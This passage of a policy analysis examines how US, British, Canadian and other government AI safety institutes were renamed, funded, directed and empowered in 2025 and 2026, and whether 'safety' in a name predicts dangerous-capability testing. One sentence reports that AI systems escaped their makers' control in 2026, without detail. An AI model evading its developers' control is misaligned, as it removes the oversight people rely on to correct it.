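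The loss of public findings about American models still matters. In late 2024 the US and UK institutes published results on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By 2026 the center's website had far more information about the weaknesses of Chinese AI than about those of the models most Americans use. The shift fits the 2025 mandate's focus on adversaries, although that mandate covers American systems too. The Action Plan is a better explanation, because it called specifically for published evaluations of Chinese models.

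### "Super intelligence"

The third name began with President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". He said in July 2025 that he couldn't stand it, and in December he tried out "supreme intelligence", according to a timeline in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). In September 2026 he asked his social media followers to choose a replacement, then told the United Nations that American documents would use "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence", and that the order mentions no consultation other than this vote.

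Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. It requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and not to "acknowledge" the old terms where the rule applies. The stated reason, which does not mention safety, is that the new term better captures the technology's promise and potential.

Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the range of technology that federal law covers. For now, SI includes everything that a 2020 statute defines as AI, roughly any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set.

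Agencies adopted the new vocabulary quickly. By the afternoon after the signing, NIST had retitled its 2017 web page on AI *Super intelligence*. On 13 November, after a network failure grounded flights across the country, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary whether AI was to blame. He replied, "We call it 'SI' around here." Hendrix thought the secretary was almost joking, but the exchange shows how little effort an official needs to comply with a rule about words, even in an emergency.

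Apart from the switch to "SI", the introduction and six tasks on NIST's current page for the center differ from the June 2025 text in only two places. In the earlier text, the center was to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which does much of the agency's other AI research, on voluntary standards and on American dominance of international standards. Both passages now say "NIST staff" instead. This gives the center more freedom to choose its partners within NIST but doesn't alter its goals, and NIST may have made the edit before the center's name changed.

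The new version also still has the center coordinate with the "Department of Defense", although the administration now calls it the Department of War, including in the June 2026 order. Whoever updated the page apparently replaced one term without reconsidering the rest. The risks to test for, the duty to serve industry and the opposition to foreign regulation are unchanged.

The clearest effect so far on the center's publications is in their titles. The center has issued practices for handling incidents in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation" and a draft on "SI-Driven Uplift". The new draft is numbered "NIST SP 2400-801", while the numbers of earlier guidance began with "NIST AI 800". The subjects would have suited the center under either of its previous names, and preparing for incidents during training is fairly close to the safety research of 2024.

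The new term could become more than a label if its legal definition changes. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until late November, to propose a definition to Congress. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, already uses the term more narrowly. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, he applies it to persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways and may soon do so in every field.

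If Congress adopted something like Hammond's definition, the center's mandate to test "commercial SI systems" would cover fewer products and focus on the most capable ones. This could give research on loss of control higher priority, but it could also leave ordinary systems, such as software that screens job applicants, without a federal body to test them. These effects would come from Congress changing the legal definition, not from the name Trump chose. In the meantime, Wiley warned, federal documents may become inconsistent with state laws and international standards that still refer to AI, which is a problem for a center whose job includes writing standards.

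### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the center informally reports to a White House office, which may matter more than its third name. Both spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the center.

Critics fear political staff could alter or suppress findings to please AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen, since an agency with the president's attention is also easier for him to direct. The theory of career concerns suggests that staff would start to consider what the White House wants before anyone tells them, much as British housing officials did with deregulation.

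An informal arrangement is also difficult to check. The center is still formally part of NIST, and its published mandate doesn't mention a White House office. If its officials take instructions from one, the formal text no longer describes who is in charge. This would be a kind of decoupling, caused by the agency's superiors rather than its staff.

The center's part in the government's newest safety policy is also unclear. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies to accept a voluntary safety pact and "tremendous self-policing". By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The center's agreements with companies would make it an obvious choice for that job, and a government that gave safety high priority would probably have assigned the job to the center or another agency.

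### Which changes the names predicted

Someone who knew only the center's names and published mandates would have predicted some of these events but missed most of the important ones.

| Change | Would the name or mandate have predicted it? | Likelier source |
|---|---|---|
| Regular assessments of Chinese models, from September 2025 | Yes, the 2025 mandate lists them | The mandate and the AI Action Plan |
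| Testing agreements with three more companies, May 2026 | Partly, but the first agreements date from 2024 | Work begun under the old name |
| A director's removal after four days, April 2026 | No | Hostility towards Anthropic |
| A pause in model reports, June 2026 | No | The White House's approach to national security |
| Findings on Chinese propaganda left out, summer 2026 | No, the mandate points the other way | Unexplained |
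| The same $10 million a year since 2024 | No | Congress |
| "SI" in new documents, autumn 2026 | Yes | The September order |
| Informal reports to the White House, autumn 2026 | No | The White House |

The June 2025 package predicted the subjects of the center's work fairly well. Carvão and colleagues were right that competition would become more prominent, and Carson was right that testing for dangerous capabilities would continue. But the new name explains little of this, because the mandate explicitly listed the assessments of Chinese models and the Action Plan repeated the instruction seven weeks later.

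The center's names and mandates did not predict how much authority it would have. Between April and June 2026, the White House weakened it through decisions about who ran it, what it could publish and which agencies led the most sensitive tests, while its title and tasks stayed the same. A government could have made the same decisions about a body called the AI Safety Institute.

### Proposals to write the center into law

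Members of Congress have proposed establishing the center in law because its position is weak. Its responsibilities now rest on executive branch decisions, which another commerce secretary could quickly revise.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write roughly the center's current work into law. The House Science Committee considered amendments to it in the last week of June 2026. Some lawmakers wanted to authorise close to $100 million a year, but a rule limiting how much a bill can add to an agency's funding set the ceiling at $20 million. The bill would raise the center's funding to that amount. It would also require a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more authority. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that the center could then do much the same work, "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

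The more ambitious Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million for the center and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. The center would also license private organisations to audit AI models and oversee their work. Leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. That summer the bill was still a discussion draft. Most Democrats objected to a section that would override state AI laws, which left the bill almost no chance of passing in that Congress. Its sponsors had begun trying to pass parts of it separately.

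Some lawmakers would rather move the center to another department, such as Energy, War or State. The Commerce Department exists mainly to create the conditions for economic growth, which can conflict with safety. This is a dual-mandate problem at the department level. Moving the center would not remove the conflict if the statute still required the center to serve industry and oppose foreign regulation.

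A statute could protect the center from some of what happened to it in 2026. A president could not abolish its statutory duties by order, and could not easily change its name if Congress wrote that into the law too. Congress could also require the center to publish its findings, which would help outside scrutiny more than any name. But the current proposals would not necessarily stop the White House from replacing a director or sending sensitive tests to the NSA. Even if a statute authorised funding, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

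## AI safety bodies in other countries and their network

Most other governments with an AI testing body use "safety" in its name. If the word affected how much priority safety gets, these bodies should do more than the renamed British and American ones to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. This comparison is rough because the bodies also differ in funding, legal powers and access to models.

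### The institutes in 2024

By October 2024, the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the EU each had a body of this kind. Araujo and colleagues surveyed the seven that month and treated the British, American and Japanese institutes as a single model.

The other four had less in common. Singapore had given the job to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre. Canada had announced an institute but published no news of its progress. France put more emphasis on innovation. The EU AI Office didn't have "safety" in its name but had an AI safety unit.

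Some critics thought the first institutes were too specialised and neglected innovation and national competitiveness, which the American mandate of 2025 later made central. Araujo and colleagues suggested that France might start a second wave of institutes that promoted AI's benefits as well as its safety, and that this model could appeal to developing countries such as India.

India announced an institute in January 2025 that relies on universities and gives much of its attention to problems such as bias and deepfakes, but the government still called it the IndiaAI Safety Institute. Australia also chose "AI Safety Institute" for the body it announced in November 2025, nine months after Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name and five months after the United States had.

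### Eight bodies compared

The figures for Singapore and the EU come from the 2024 survey and cover only the cost of setting up.

| Body | Legal basis | Published budget or staff | Power to compel companies | Main output in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government decision | C$50 million over five years from 2024, and C$50 million announced in 2026 | None | Research grants, joint tests and advice on reporting results |
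| Japan AI Safety Institute | Government decision | Unclear in 2024 | None | Guides to testing, and joint tests |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | About 30 staff planned at launch | None of its own | Research and joint tests |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute (Digital Trust Centre) | Government designation of a university centre | US$37 million in 2022 | None | Leading joint tests of models and agents |
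| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Part of a government programme, the IndiaAI Mission | Funded through the programme | None | University projects on bias, deepfakes and other risks |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Government decision | A$29.9 million | None | Starting work in 2026, and joining the Alignment Project |
| France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Government decision, with no new legal entity | Uses the staff of existing public bodies | None | Joint tests and research on evaluation |
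| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | €46.5 million | Can demand information, test models and fine companies | A code of practice for general-purpose AI, and enforcement of the Act |

Unlike any of the bodies with "safety" in their names, the EU AI Office can make a company hand over a model, although its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began only in August 2026. The code of practice it published in July 2025 asks developers of the most capable models to assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first safety institutes set out to study similar subjects, but the AI Office has given that work a stronger legal basis than any of them, despite not having "safety" in its name.

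South Korea has done the most to protect the name of its AI safety institute. Its AI Basic Act provides for the institute, so a minister cannot rename it just by announcing a new name, as happened in Britain and the United States. But the Act only allows the science minister to run an institute and does not set its budget, so a government could keep the name and let the work shrink.

### Canada keeps the word

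Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 and has never renamed it. The institute aims to advance the science of AI safety, according to its page *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The risks it covers include fraud, impersonation, and AI systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". It belongs to the government department for innovation and industry, which also has an interest in seeing Canadian AI companies grow.

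Ministers' statements about safety have changed much more than the institute's name. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, promised in his first speech in the job to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*. A month later he announced that Canada would fund alignment research with Britain, and said new AI systems should be "not only powerful but also reliable" (Government of Canada (2025)).

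Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 combined the two messages. It aimed to raise the share of businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034 and add C$200 billion to the economy, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's launch announcement (2026). A fact list in the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) called security and safety "paramount".

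*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) treats safety as a condition for growth. It argues that people will not adopt a technology they think is dangerous, so trust is "not a brake on innovation". It offers some evidence for this, an international study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. The argument gives officials a good reason to make products reliable and protect users' privacy. It is a weaker reason to study whether future systems might escape human control, because that work may do little to persuade a small business to buy AI software this year.

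By the autumn, ministers were putting safety first. In September, amid global alarm about AI's risks, Solomon called safety a key priority and discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 governments. The board would evaluate models before release (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). In November a minister called Canadians' safety, including the safety of their privacy and data, "our number one priority" (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, 2026). A week later Prime Minister Mark Carney called the lack of global rules an "enormous risk" and mentioned biological hazards among the dangers (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026).

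The institute kept the same name while a minister went from wanting fewer warnings to proposing, fifteen months later, international tests before release, so an observer who relied on the name would have missed the change.

### What Canada's institute has funded

Much of the institute's research money goes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that received C$27 million to run a safety programme. Davidson (2026) reported in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that the programme spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects in its first year. That was about 9% of the total. New grant programmes often start slowly, so this figure does not by itself mean that safety had low priority.

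The first ten projects received C$100,000 each for a year (Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, leads a project that looks for the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, according to CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). Other projects deal with disinformation campaigns and the risks of companion chatbots. The Vector Institute, a research centre in Toronto, compared the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models.

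In February 2025, before Solomon became minister, Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme's directors had decided to begin with known and emerging risks. They would leave for later the possibility that AI much more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. That same month the British institute dropped "safety" from its name, and it later expanded its work on loss of control. Judging by the names alone, an observer would have expected the Canadian institute to give this subject more priority than the British one.

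The Canadian programme also covers loss of control. In February 2026 it added four projects through the British-led Alignment Project, each worth up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). It also covers algorithmic bias and discrimination, which the British mandate excludes, and in March it funded eight projects in the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). So "safety" in a name may be associated more with a broader range of subjects than with closer attention to the most dangerous ones. Two countries are too few to establish this, and the British exclusion came from the mandate, not the name.

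The 2026 strategy promised the institute C$50 million to track new risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". The commitment doesn't specify whether this money is on top of the C$50 million from 2024, although the word "expand" suggests it is. The strategy gives the same amount to a programme that helps artists and other creators use AI. It gives C$130 million to turning AI research into businesses (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*).

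The institute's own publications have been modest. In July 2026, about 20 months after its launch, it published its first blog post, which advised evaluators on what information to share about their tests. By then, the British and American bodies had published results on particular models.

### The Network's new name

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. In its mission statement, the network promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The network planned to work on fake or AI-generated content, tests of general-purpose models and risk assessments for advanced systems, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

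In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, cited a draft document that explained the new name as a "re-focus" of priorities. The official announcement, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, added that the science of measuring AI had to keep up with the technology, and that public trust helps adoption. Britain became the network's coordinator, and the members stayed the same.

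The announcement does not identify who proposed the new name. Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes by then, so "Network of AI Safety Institutes" no longer described two of its leading members. There was also a political reason for the change, since the Trump administration could more comfortably belong to a group concerned with measurement. Either reason would be enough, but they do not show who proposed it. The American center remained involved, and NIST publicised the list of testing practices that the Network published under its new name.

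Those practices are mostly about method. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, Network members agree that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it, and report how uncertain the results are. They also want tests in different languages, because safeguards that work in one may fail in another. The word "safety" appears in the summary only as part of the Network's former name.

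The members disagreed on whether tests should use a "risk model", meaning a theory of how what is being measured could lead to real harm. A test without one can show that an AI model is good at chemistry, but not whether this makes a chemical attack more likely. The disagreement suggests that the Network's work now extends to measuring ordinary performance. However, members also discussed how much they could publish without helping others reproduce "concerning capabilities", so they were still working on dangerous capabilities.

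The Network was interested in testing methods before it was renamed. In 2025, while "safety" was still in its name, members ran joint tests of how models behave in different languages and of whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud and cyberattacks. The organisers presented these tests mainly as a way to improve testing, not to judge particular models. After the renaming, members met again in Seoul and produced a document on best practice, announced in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The new name therefore describes much of what the Network was already doing. The Network's published guidance would be almost as useful to a company that wants to advertise its model's accuracy as to a safety institute.

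Not every member's website uses the new name. The Canadian institute's page, which includes the blog post from July 2026, still says the institute works with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

### Does the word predict the testing?

So far, "safety" in a body's name is a poor guide to whether it tests models for dangerous capabilities. The British institute has done the most prominent testing of this kind, and both it and the American center have continued testing since dropping the word from their names. Most of the bodies that kept or chose "safety" have published guides, awarded grants and held joint exercises.

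Budget explains the differences somewhat better, because the British institute has far more money than the others, but it cannot explain the gap between Canada and the United States. Canada's original C$50 million over five years comes to about US$7 million a year, not far below the American center's US$10 million, yet the American center has published many more assessments of particular models.

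Access to models probably explains more of that difference. The leading American developers signed agreements with the center, and some also share their models with Britain. This is partly true by definition, since nobody can test an unreleased model without access to it. Access may also be a result of good testing, because companies are more willing to share a model with people who can find its flaws. Any institute with enough skill and computing power can test a publicly downloadable model, such as GLM-5.2, so a lack of agreements doesn't fully explain why some bodies have published so little.

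Legal power is the hardest factor to judge. Britain and the United States have tested many models without it, and the EU has had its full powers for only about four months. Such powers may matter more if companies stop cooperating, as they briefly did with Britain in September 2026 at the White House's request.

Counting Britain and the United States, there are only ten bodies to compare. That is too few to cover every combination of name, budget, access and legal power, since even two values for each factor would give sixteen combinations. Most of these bodies are also less than three years old, and their governments chose their names, budgets and powers at about the same time.

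Some agencies are hard to classify by name. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre is also the Singapore AI Safety Institute, and the French word *sécurité* in INESIA's title can mean either safety or security. The agencies' tests are even harder to count, because some bodies may share their results only with companies or other parts of government. An institute that does this could look inactive in a comparison of published work.
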